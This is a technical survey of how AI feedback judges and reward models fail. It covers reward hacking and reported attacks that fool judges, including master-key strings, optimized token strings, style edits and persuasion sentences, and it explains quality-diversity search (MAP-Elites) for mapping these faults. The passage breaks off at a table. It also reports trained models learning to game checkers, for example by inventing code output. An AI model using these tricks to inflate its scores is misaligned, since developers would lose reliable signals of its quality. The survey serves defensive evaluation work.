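# Quality-diversity search for mapping the failure modes of AI feedback judges

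## AI feedback judges and what it means to map their failures

An AI feedback judge is a model that scores, compares or checks the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to rank models, clean training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where human raters would be too slow and expensive. One way to find a judge's mistakes is to attack it with a program that searches for inputs that the judge scores too highly and returns the worst case it finds. Quality-diversity search, for which MAP-Elites is the standard algorithm, instead keeps the strongest example from each region of a space of variations. A developer who runs it on a judge might get a map of the judge's failures rather than a single example.

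### Three kinds of judge

The simplest kind is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with written grading instructions. A developer gives it a customer's question and a chatbot's reply, asks for a helpfulness rating from 1 to 10, and gets back a 7 with a sentence of reasons. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write such a judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

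Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $X_n$ is the $n$ samples under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and $R$ is the verdict. The judge scores a single sample, compares two, and ranks more than two. Because $C$ is part of the function, changing a line of the instructions creates a new judge, which may make new mistakes.

Many prompted judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the medical benchmark HealthBench scores replies. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other medication, and −4 for stating a wrong dose. A reply that advises emergency care but gets the dose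 wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the wrong dose, the same reply earns 5/8, or 0.625, which is five times the correct score.

A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score that represents human preference. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. In the usual (Bradley–Terry) setup, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that about 82% of raters would choose A. Only the difference matters, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Some reward models now work much like prompted judges. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

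A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning. For example, a three-step solution to a school arithmetic problem with a slip in the last step might get step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. These can be combined into a single score by taking the mean, which is 0.67, or the minimum, which is 0.2. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, count the choice of rule as part of the judge, which seems right, since a solution can pass under one rule and fail under the other.

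### Where developers use them

The most visible use of LLM judges is in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two widely used tests of chatbots. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that an inflated score benefits anyone whose work the judge is marking, such as the developer of a competing model, a student in an automatically graded exam or an entrant in a coding contest.

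Judges also filter the data that models learn from. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge of 3.8 billion parameters to rate synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 4 or higher. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 decided which training samples were too similar to benchmark questions to keep. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a judge passed 2,871 records of AI agents at work and rejected 1,542. A second judge agreed with the first on 91 of 100 sampled records, but this is weaker evidence that the first judge was right than it seems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine frontier judges together amount to about two independent votes.

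In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Programs can check arithmetic or run code, but advice and essays need a judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced conventional reward models for such tasks with a generative one that follows rubrics, and the model in training plays that role itself. Nvidia released *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) together with the generative reward model used to train it. Cost pushes developers toward weaker judges. Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, their reference judge, and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B, under the cheaper protocol they used for training.

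### Why optimization makes an error matter more

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a numerical example that has three possible answers. The judge's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Judge's score |
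|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On a random sample of answers, this judge looks fine because it ranks A above B and C rarely appears. Suppose a developer uses the same judge for best-of-n sampling, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With one draw, average acceptability is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84 because A usually beats B. With a hundred, it drops to 0.47 because C appears at least once in 87% of cases and wins whenever it appears.

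*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave this rise and fall its common name, overoptimization, and documented it for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model gets better at earning high scores from the judge, but those scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining reward through the judge's faults. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to answers that were rare in the judge's training data, for which the score depends mostly on surface signs of quality.

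Reward hacking can happen without an attacker or any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which automatically rewriting a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

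A small bias in the reward can give a model a noticeable verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI does not say whether a judge model computed the signal, but the mechanism would be the same if one did.

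*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. True quality can't be observed directly in a normal training run, so the researchers added a known bias. One judge graded answers against the rubric, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. In six of eight combinations of dataset and bias, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. No hacking appeared in the other two combinations, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded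 feature was too rare in the model's answers for training to reinforce it.

### Random errors, biases and exploits

An error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a judge will do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise, which depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is correct, from systematic error, which depends on some other property of the question or answer. Random noise is the milder problem. If a judge accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones at random, right answers still outscore wrong ones on average, by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With both shares at 20%, $J$ is 0.6, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers. The signal can become too weak, however, and Gupta and Joshi list models that lost accuracy or collapsed under heavy noise.

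Models can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors during training. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal sums with a checker they had altered to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it but mostly still did the sum, and accuracy leveled off below its normal value. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code that was never run and to make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy then fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The rate of false acceptances at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

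Some systematic errors are harmless. In Wahi's example, a judge adds the same constant to every score, so every score is wrong but the answers are still ranked perfectly. The harm depends on where the errors lie and whether optimization can reach them. Agreement with a reference, the usual summary of a judge's quality, does not capture this. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model with different judges and got a final score of 0.37 with GPT oss 20B and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B had agreed better with the reference judges. They did not trace which errors made the difference. Across their runs, agreement was still informative, particularly for spotting very weak judges, and cheap judges often did nearly as well as the best. Agreement figures can also overstate a judge's quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to match human labels 80% of the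 time on 15 directories of code matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

A systematic bias is a tendency across many inputs. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in all five reward models they tested. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average.

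An exploit is a concrete input that makes use of such a weakness. It raises the score of the target judge, the judge whose failures someone is searching for, although an independent check shows that the output is no better, or is worse. That independent check is the verifier. (Papers on reinforcement learning often use the same word for the judge inside the training loop.) Shihab and Afrin give a strict version for mathematical reasoning. Start from a correct solution $x$ with score $S(x)$ and edit it into $x'$. The exploit gain is

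$$\ell = \max\big(S(x') - S(x),\, 0\big) \quad \text{if } x \text{ is correct and } x' \text{ is wrong, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the correct solution scores 0.80 and the wrong one scores 0.86, the gain is 0.06. If the wrong one scores 0.75, the gain is zero, even though a judge with a pass mark of 0.7 would accept it. The second case is an ordinary misclassification, but optimizing the score from the correct solution would not favor the edit, because the edit lowers the score.

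### A peak or a map

A failure mode is a family of exploits that work for the same reason. The failure space is the set of all inputs on which the judge errs, arranged along chosen axes such as the length of a reply or the kind of false claim in it. We can't directly observe whether two exploits work for the same reason, but if a fix aimed at one also stops the other, they probably belong to the same failure mode.

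Suppose a judge scores replies to customers who want a refund from 0 to 10, and it has ten separate faults. It adds three points for any reply that cites a policy number, real or not. It adds a little less for promising a callback that the company does not offer, less again for restating the complaint at length, and so on. A single-objective attack keeps only the highest-scoring replies, so it favors those that cite policy numbers. It may well return a hundred exploits, each with a different invented number. If the developer then makes the judge check policy numbers against the company's real list, all hundred stop working. The developer has no known exploits left, but the judge still has nine faults, and a chatbot trained against it can learn to promise callbacks.

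Ten exploits, one for each fault, would have told the developer far more. A developer who has only the highest-scoring exploit and its variants cannot tell whether the judge has one weakness or ten. Ten distinct exploits might also show that several faults share a cause, such as the judge never checking factual claims, that a single larger repair could fix. The hundred variants are still useful because they show how reliably one fault occurs and supply examples for fixing it. If one fault is serious enough, such as giving full marks to an empty reply, the developer should deal with it before mapping the rest.

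Shihab and Afrin make the same case for quality-diversity search, arguing that single-objective attacks tend to return many variants of one strategy. Experiments are needed to show how strong that tendency is, whether quality-diversity search can find many different failure modes of a real judge, and whether it finds more of them than an ordinary attack with the same query budget (the number of evaluations allowed). The comparison with an ordinary attack is the harder test, because a developer can also restart that attack from a hundred different places and discard the duplicates.

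## How judge failures are found without a diversity archive

Researchers mostly look for a judge's faults in one of two ways. Some attack the judge with inputs designed by hand or found by a single-objective search. Others have a language model guess at the judge's biases in plain English, then test each guess. These methods are the baseline for quality-diversity search.

### Empty answers that pass

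Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the simplest attack by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only a stock opening line, such as "Thought process:". The judge kept marking these answers correct, even though it was given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the two matched.

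The researchers then collected ten such strings, which they call master keys. Some are a punctuation mark or a blank space, and the rest are opening phrases in several languages. They submitted each one as the whole answer to questions from five reasoning benchmarks and measured the false positive rate, the share of these non-answers that the judge accepted. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted up to 35% of answers consisting only of punctuation. The rates on one benchmark, a set of questions from many subjects, were as follows.

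| Judge | Average over the ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one. The low figures for o1 don't hold on every benchmark, since it accepted one opening phrase 10.8% of the time on a benchmark of open-ended reasoning questions. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not.

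Ten hand-picked strings leave open how many others would work. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search. Their program explores short pieces of text that the judge itself, as a language model, rates as likely continuations, and keeps those that turn a "no" into a "yes". It reads the verdict from the gap between the judge's internal scores for the two words:

$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$$

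The verdict flips when $F$ drops below zero. Earlier optimized attacks tended to produce gibberish, which a model in training would never write. These strings are ordinary enough for a model to produce by chance, so they are more relevant to reward hacking.

The researchers tested six open judges, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions where the judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer had at least one string that worked. Against Llama 3.3 70B on competition mathematics, the program had 936 strings, while the master-key baseline had ten. The median string succeeded about 30% of the time. If ten such strings worked independently, at least one would succeed on a given question about 97% of the time. A rate above 90% therefore reflects many attempts and could come from a single fault.

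Strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on LMUnit-70B, a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. Under attack, it gave a 4 or 5 to 80.9% of answers that a benchmark lists as the worse of two. It was already lenient without the attack, giving those scores to 37.7% of them.

All these rates come from replacing the whole answer with the string. When the researchers instead added the string to the end of a wrong solution, success fell to 23% or less on the Qwen and Gemma judges and 27.5% on the small Llama judge, but stayed at 58.1% on Omni-Judge, which specializes in mathematics. Training could still fail when the models had never seen the strings. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another collapsed into wrong answers that the judge accepted. No run collapsed after the researchers retrained the judge on the strings.

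A follow-up test found a difference between judges that their success rates did not show. The researchers removed every string that contained special symbols, formatting markers or words associated with a verdict. The success rate on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so its weakness was mostly to odd formatting, which a developer can strip out. On Qwen3-30B, the rate only fell from 98.3% to 94.5%. That judge has a different fault, since a single everyday word could flip between 50% and 87% of its verdicts, depending on the dataset. The researchers later sorted their strings into nine mechanisms, but the search ranked them by how many questions each one worked on.

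### Style and persuasion

Changes of style are harder to catch than empty answers, which a developer can screen out with a length check. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called BITE, which starts from a good answer and tries to raise its score without changing its meaning. BITE chooses from eight edits based on known biases, such as making the answer longer or changing its tone. A helper model applies an edit, the judge scores the result, and the program learns which edits raise the score for which answers.

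This is a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. BITE picks the edit with the highest sum of estimated gain and a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one edit has an estimated gain of 0.4 points and a bonus of 0.1, and another has a gain of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.5. BITE tries the second, whose total is higher because its gain is less certain. The bonus shrinks as results come in.

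With 25 queries per question, BITE raised the scores given by five judges by 1.3 points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 2.0 points (Qwen3-235B) on a 9-point scale. The other three judges were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best competing attack on each judge gained 1.1 to 1.9 points, although some competitors had only one attempt. A test on automated reviews of research papers gives a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63 with BITE, to 7.31 with a version that chose edits at random from the same menu, and to 6.84 with repeated general rewriting. General rewriting alone would have given 1.17 points of BITE's 1.96-point gain. The varied menu added 0.47, and learning which edits to use added 0.32.

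Longer answers and italics raised scores from all five judges, but special characters raised scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Answers optimized for one judge mostly failed to fool the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a map of one judge's failures applies to another. BITE also doesn't produce such a map. It keeps a small pool of answers and drops the lowest-scoring one when the pool is full, so the pool can fill up with versions of the same trick.

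In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed their attacks by hand. They had GPT-4o write mathematics solutions with deliberate errors, added a persuasive sentence to each, and asked 14 judges for a score from 0 to 5. The seven kinds of persuasion included flattery, pity, appeals to experts and claims that the judge had approved similar work before. The largest average rise from one technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised another judge's scores by up to 10.6%.

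The researchers counted any rise in score as a success, which makes some of these techniques look better than they are. Across four judges and six benchmarks, the claim of past approval raised the score in 22 of 24 cases, which is convincing. Appeals to the majority raised it in 11 cases and appeals to pity in 7, but we would expect 12 if the sentences had no effect and scores moved at random. With GPT-4o, appeals to the majority lowered the score on all six benchmarks. A judge that marks an answer down for an irrelevant sentence is also wrong, but a search for only the largest rise would miss this kind of error.

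### Comparing attacks and defenses

Each of these studies uses its own judges and definition of success. RobustJudge, the test bench that Li and colleagues built for *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, puts 15 attacks and 8 defenses through the same procedure. An attack may actually improve the answer, so the main measure takes the change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the change in a separate measure of quality. If the score rises by 0.3 and quality by 0.1, the result is 0.2.

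The strongest attack was a fixed template that combines several known tricks. On machine translation, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when judges scored one answer and 51.1% of the time when they compared two. These rates are not directly comparable, because any undeserved increase in a single score counts as success, while in a comparison the judge has to choose a deliberately poor answer over the reference.

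More surprisingly, the seven attacks that used optimization did no better than this template, and several did much worse. Those that optimized their text on one model and then tried it on another did especially badly. All seven had fixed budgets, so they might improve with more computing power. Still, these results suggest that beating a weak optimizer would be little evidence that quality-diversity search works well.

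Success also varied by task and judge, which an overall average would hide. The average success rate across three attacks and four judges was 74.0% for comparisons of code summaries but only about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Within mathematics, it ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

None of the defenses both stopped the attacks and left normal judging intact. Breaking the text into unusual tokens cut attack success from about 60% to 16.8%, but it preserved only 29.7% of the judge's normal scoring behavior. Having another language model flag suspicious answers left attack success at 27.3% and let through only two thirds of honest answers. Adding instructions to the judge's prompt did little harm to normal scoring, but it hardly reduced attack success.

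The newest judges in these attack studies, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, date from August 2025, so the percentages are not estimates for the models developers use as judges in late 2026. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet and master keys suggest that later models resisted some known attacks better. But RobustJudge found no consistent advantage for reasoning models, and BITE raised the scores given by every judge it was tried on.

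### Describing biases in words

An attack gives a developer examples of failures, but someone still has to work out what they have in common. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched directly for descriptions of what a reward model gets wrong. They looked for response features that Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, favors and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors.

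The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests for medical advice, and searched each one separately. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favored only bold text among seven kinds of formatting, but on how-to questions it also strongly favored lists, which a search over the broad mixture would have missed.

For each topic, language models write user prompts and several responses to each, and the reward model scores the responses. Another language model reads the ranked responses and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention that the aim is to find biases, since it might then repeat well-known ones. It also gets the ranking in reverse order, which encourages it to look for faults in responses that actually scored well. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates to start the search.

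To test a candidate, a rewriting model adds the feature to an existing response and changes as little else as possible. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. The reward model's bias toward feature $A$ is the average difference in reward:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{A=1}$ is the version with the feature and $y_{A=0}$ is the version without it. The stronger judge compares the same two versions, and $J(A)$ is its win rate for the version with the feature, where a tie counts as half a win. A feature is considered a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$.

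Suppose adding flattery to three responses changes their rewards by +1.2, −0.3 and +0.6. Then $R(A)$ is 0.5. If the stronger judge prefers the plain version twice and calls the last pair a tie, $J(A)$ is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, so flattery would be a candidate bias.

The search looks for candidates with a high $R$ and a low $J$, but there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. It therefore discards some of the worst candidates on each measure and then uses Pareto selection, which favors candidates that no other candidate beats on both. For example, a candidate with $R = 0.9$ and $J = 0.2$ and one with $R = 0.4$ and $J = 0.03$ would both stay, but one with $R = 0.3$ and $J = 0.3$ is worse than either of them on both measures. A language model then writes four variations on each survivor, and the survivors and their variations enter the next round. The main runs had five rounds and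 tested 320 candidates per topic.

A search that tests 320 ideas will find some that look good by luck. The researchers therefore retested the last ten or so on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. With ten candidates, the original p-value must be below 0.005 to pass a threshold of 0.05. The researchers removed duplicates and features that people would not mind by hand.

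This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included claiming to have run a search, opening with a statement of political neutrality, and ending with "Hope this helps!" The final test used unseen prompts and a stricter threshold of 0.01, and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the stronger judge. The other seven failed despite passing all the earlier checks, which suggests that a looser procedure would let through many false leads.

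The strangest candidate was a preference for three spaces between words, which appeared in responses about politics. The researchers traced its ancestry.

| Round | Feature | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small misspellings and typos | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Words written twice | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Exactly three spaces separating words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

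The line began with a typo that happened to appear in one sampled response. The reward model penalized the line's first two features, so neither was a bias. They probably survived because the stronger judge rated them so low that few candidates could beat them on that measure. A search that kept only the features with the highest reward would have dropped typos at the start and never reached spacing.

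A finding can also be worded too narrowly. On questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favored responses with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description, which covered any specific invented detail about the event. The effect was large, with $R(A) = 2.52$ and $J(A) = 0.156$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 93% that a person would prefer the response with the invented details. The original finding was correct, but a developer who fixed only the unsourced quotations would have left most of the fault in place.

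### Does evolution help?

A simpler search would propose all 320 candidates at once and keep the best, without any rounds of variation. This is best-of-N again, applied to ideas rather than answers. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues needed a score that rewards a varied list, so they defined diversity-adjusted bias strength:

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big)$$

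The biases are ordered from strongest to weakest, and $e_i$ is a vector that represents the meaning of description $i$. The product $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 when two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so a bias counts for less if it resembles a stronger one. For example, suppose three biases have strengths 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third's highest similarity to either is 0.2, the total is 1.0 + 0.08 + 0.4, or 1.48.

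Five rounds with four variations per survivor did best, followed by three rounds with eight variations, and then best-of-N. The comparison was reasonably fair in the amount of testing allowed, since the published settings imply at most about 11,300 tests of a feature on a prompt for the five-round search and 10,200 for each of the others. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced biases to compare, so the ranking could change with more runs. The score also measures whether descriptions differ in meaning, and two biases with different descriptions may still have the same cause.

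Adding a feature to see if the reward rises is also only half of a possible test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another, and checked its explanations in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower it. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. So even plausible explanations of what a judge likes were wrong, or at least incomplete, more than half the time.

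### BiasScope and its low bar

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for prompted judges that compare two answers. The search starts with a library of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A helper model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show one of these biases. The target judge then compares the rewritten answer with the better one and explains its choice. If the judge chooses wrongly, the search prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further, which is meant to reveal more. The helper model reads this explanation, names the apparent bias, and discards it if it is too similar to one in the library.

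The search then validates the proposed bias on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 620 pairs with objectively right and wrong answers. The helper rewrites all the wrong answers to show the bias. If the target judge makes more errors than it did on the originals, the search adds the bias to the library, and the next round can use it. The search runs for up to four rounds.

Lai and colleagues tried this method on seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and validated between 14 biases (Qwen3-8B) and 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) per judge. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had been most accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

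Any increase in errors, however small, counts as validation, and there is no significance test. If a rewrite had no real effect, chance alone would still raise the error rate about half the time. If rewriting changed the verdict on 10% of the 620 pairs, at random in either direction, the net change in errors would have a standard deviation of about 8 pairs, or 1.3 percentage points. An increase of less than 2 points would therefore be weak evidence of a real effect.

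For Qwen3-8B, the low bar let in two doubtful biases out of 14, so it is not the main problem for this judge. "Moral licensing" passed with an error rate of 37.1%, against 36.7% for the original answers, a difference of two or three pairs. When the researchers measured the judge's error rate on the original answers again in later rounds, it was also 37.1%. "Stereotype bias" passed with a rise of 0.8 points. The other 12 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

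The main problem with the 14 biases is that they overlap. One of them, length bias, was already in the starting library. The list also includes "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as "action bias" and "actionable information bias". At least seven of the 14 definitions describe a preference for longer, more detailed or more fully explained answers. The list may therefore describe only five or six separate faults, though a developer could read it as 14.

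Length may explain much of the effect as well. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting made the worse answers about a third longer and raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral 7B, shortening the answers reduced the rise from 20 points to 1.4. Lai and colleagues reasonably take the remaining difference as evidence that length doesn't explain the whole effect, but most of the effect disappeared. Shortening an answer can also remove the passage that showed the bias, so the test can't measure exactly how much of the effect was due to length.

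The method has produced a strong result. The researchers took ten biases found in the smallest judge, used them to rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, and kept the pairs that fooled a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in both answer orders. After human review, 1,178 pairs remained. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original benchmark to 74.7% on these pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 23.4% to 47.5%, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five models tested, went from 11.9% to 20.4%. These figures overstate how common the errors are, because the researchers kept only pairs that had already fooled a judge. They still show that searching a small model, which takes little compute, can find faults that matter in much larger ones.

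### How much was missed

A list of 48 biases may be incomplete, because the number found depends heavily on the helper model used to search for them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, BiasScope validated 29 biases when Qwen2.5-72B was the helper, 19 with gpt-oss-120B and 9 with gpt-oss-20B. In another test, one round on a quarter of a dataset found 12 biases in Mistral 7B, and one round on the full dataset found 27. Lai and colleagues report that the number of new biases levels off after a few rounds, but this may only mean that the helper can't find more with that dataset.

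The search of Skywork-V2-8B has the same gap. It found nothing in 13 of the 20 topics, and there is no way to tell whether the reward model was sound on those topics or the search was poor. Wang and colleagues tried to measure what they were missing by planting artificial biases in a reward model. The first stage often detected a planted bias even when its effect on the reward was small compared with random noise, but it did much worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had the relevant feature. Rare features matter because optimization can lead a model toward them.

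Attack success rates don't fill the gap, because they are shares of questions or answers, not of faults.

Two independent searches of the same judge would give a rough estimate of its total number of biases, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds 20 biases, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first search found two thirds of what the second found. If it also found two thirds of all the biases, there are about 30. This would probably be an underestimate, since both searches are likely to find the obvious ones. The method also requires deciding when two descriptions refer to the same bias, and the overlapping names on BiasScope's list show how hard that is.

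A more direct approach is to divide the possible inputs into regions before searching, then record every region tested, including those where the judge gets the answer right.

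## How quality-diversity search works

To run quality-diversity (QD) search on a judge, a developer supplies two functions. The fitness $f(x)$ measures how useful a candidate $x$ is to the search. Here it could be the exploit gain, which is the undeserved rise in the judge's score. The descriptor $b(x)$ is a short list of measured features, such as length, that determines the candidate's place on the map. The developer then divides the map into $M$ regions, called cells, $C_1$ to $C_M$.

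The goal, as Nikolaidis (2024) sets it out in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, is to find a candidate for every cell and make their total fitness as large as possible:

$$\max J = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x_i), \qquad b(x_i) \in C_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the elite of cell $i$, the best candidate found there so far, and an empty cell adds nothing. With a single cell, this is ordinary optimization. With many cells, a candidate competes only with others in its cell, so a half-point exploit still counts even if another cell has a three-point one. The search does not optimize the features, so a long reply is no better for the search than a short one. By contrast, the Pareto selection used to find biases in Skywork-V2-8B pushed both of its measures toward an extreme.

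Roboticists already use QD search to look for failures. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested a program that helps a person steer a robot arm toward one of two bottles with a joystick. Fitness was the time the arm took, up to ten seconds. The axes of the map were the distance between the bottles and how far the person's input strayed from the best path. The worst case overall might be a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. More surprisingly, the map also showed that when the bottles stood one behind the other in front of the robot, the arm never reached the intended bottle, even with nearly perfect input.

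### MAP-Elites, step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites.

1. Create an empty archive with one slot per cell.
2. Generate some random candidates as seeds, then evaluate and place each one as in steps 5 and 6.
3. Pick one of the stored elites at random.
4. Make a copy of it with a random change.
5. Measure the copy's fitness and its descriptor.
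6. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, or the copy is fitter than the elite there, store the copy. Otherwise, discard it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the query budget runs out.

Every filled cell has the same chance of supplying the parent in step 3, so a weak elite gets as many offspring on average as the strongest one. Nobody knows in advance which text will land in an empty cell, so the search can only vary existing elites and check where the results fall. A cell may stay empty because no possible input belongs in it or because the search never produced one that does, and the archive looks the same either way.

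### A worked example

The refund judge from earlier scores replies from 0 to 10, and it gives a plain reply 5.0. The map has three types of edit (invented policy numbers, false promises of a callback, and restated complaints) and three amounts (one added sentence, two or three, and four or more). Fitness is the rise in the judge's score, or zero if the score doesn't rise. In this example, a verifier confirms that none of the edits makes the reply better.

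The last column of the table shows the same seven evaluations for a hill-climber, a search that keeps only the best candidate it has seen.

| No. | Parent | Cell | Gain | MAP-Elites | Hill-climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
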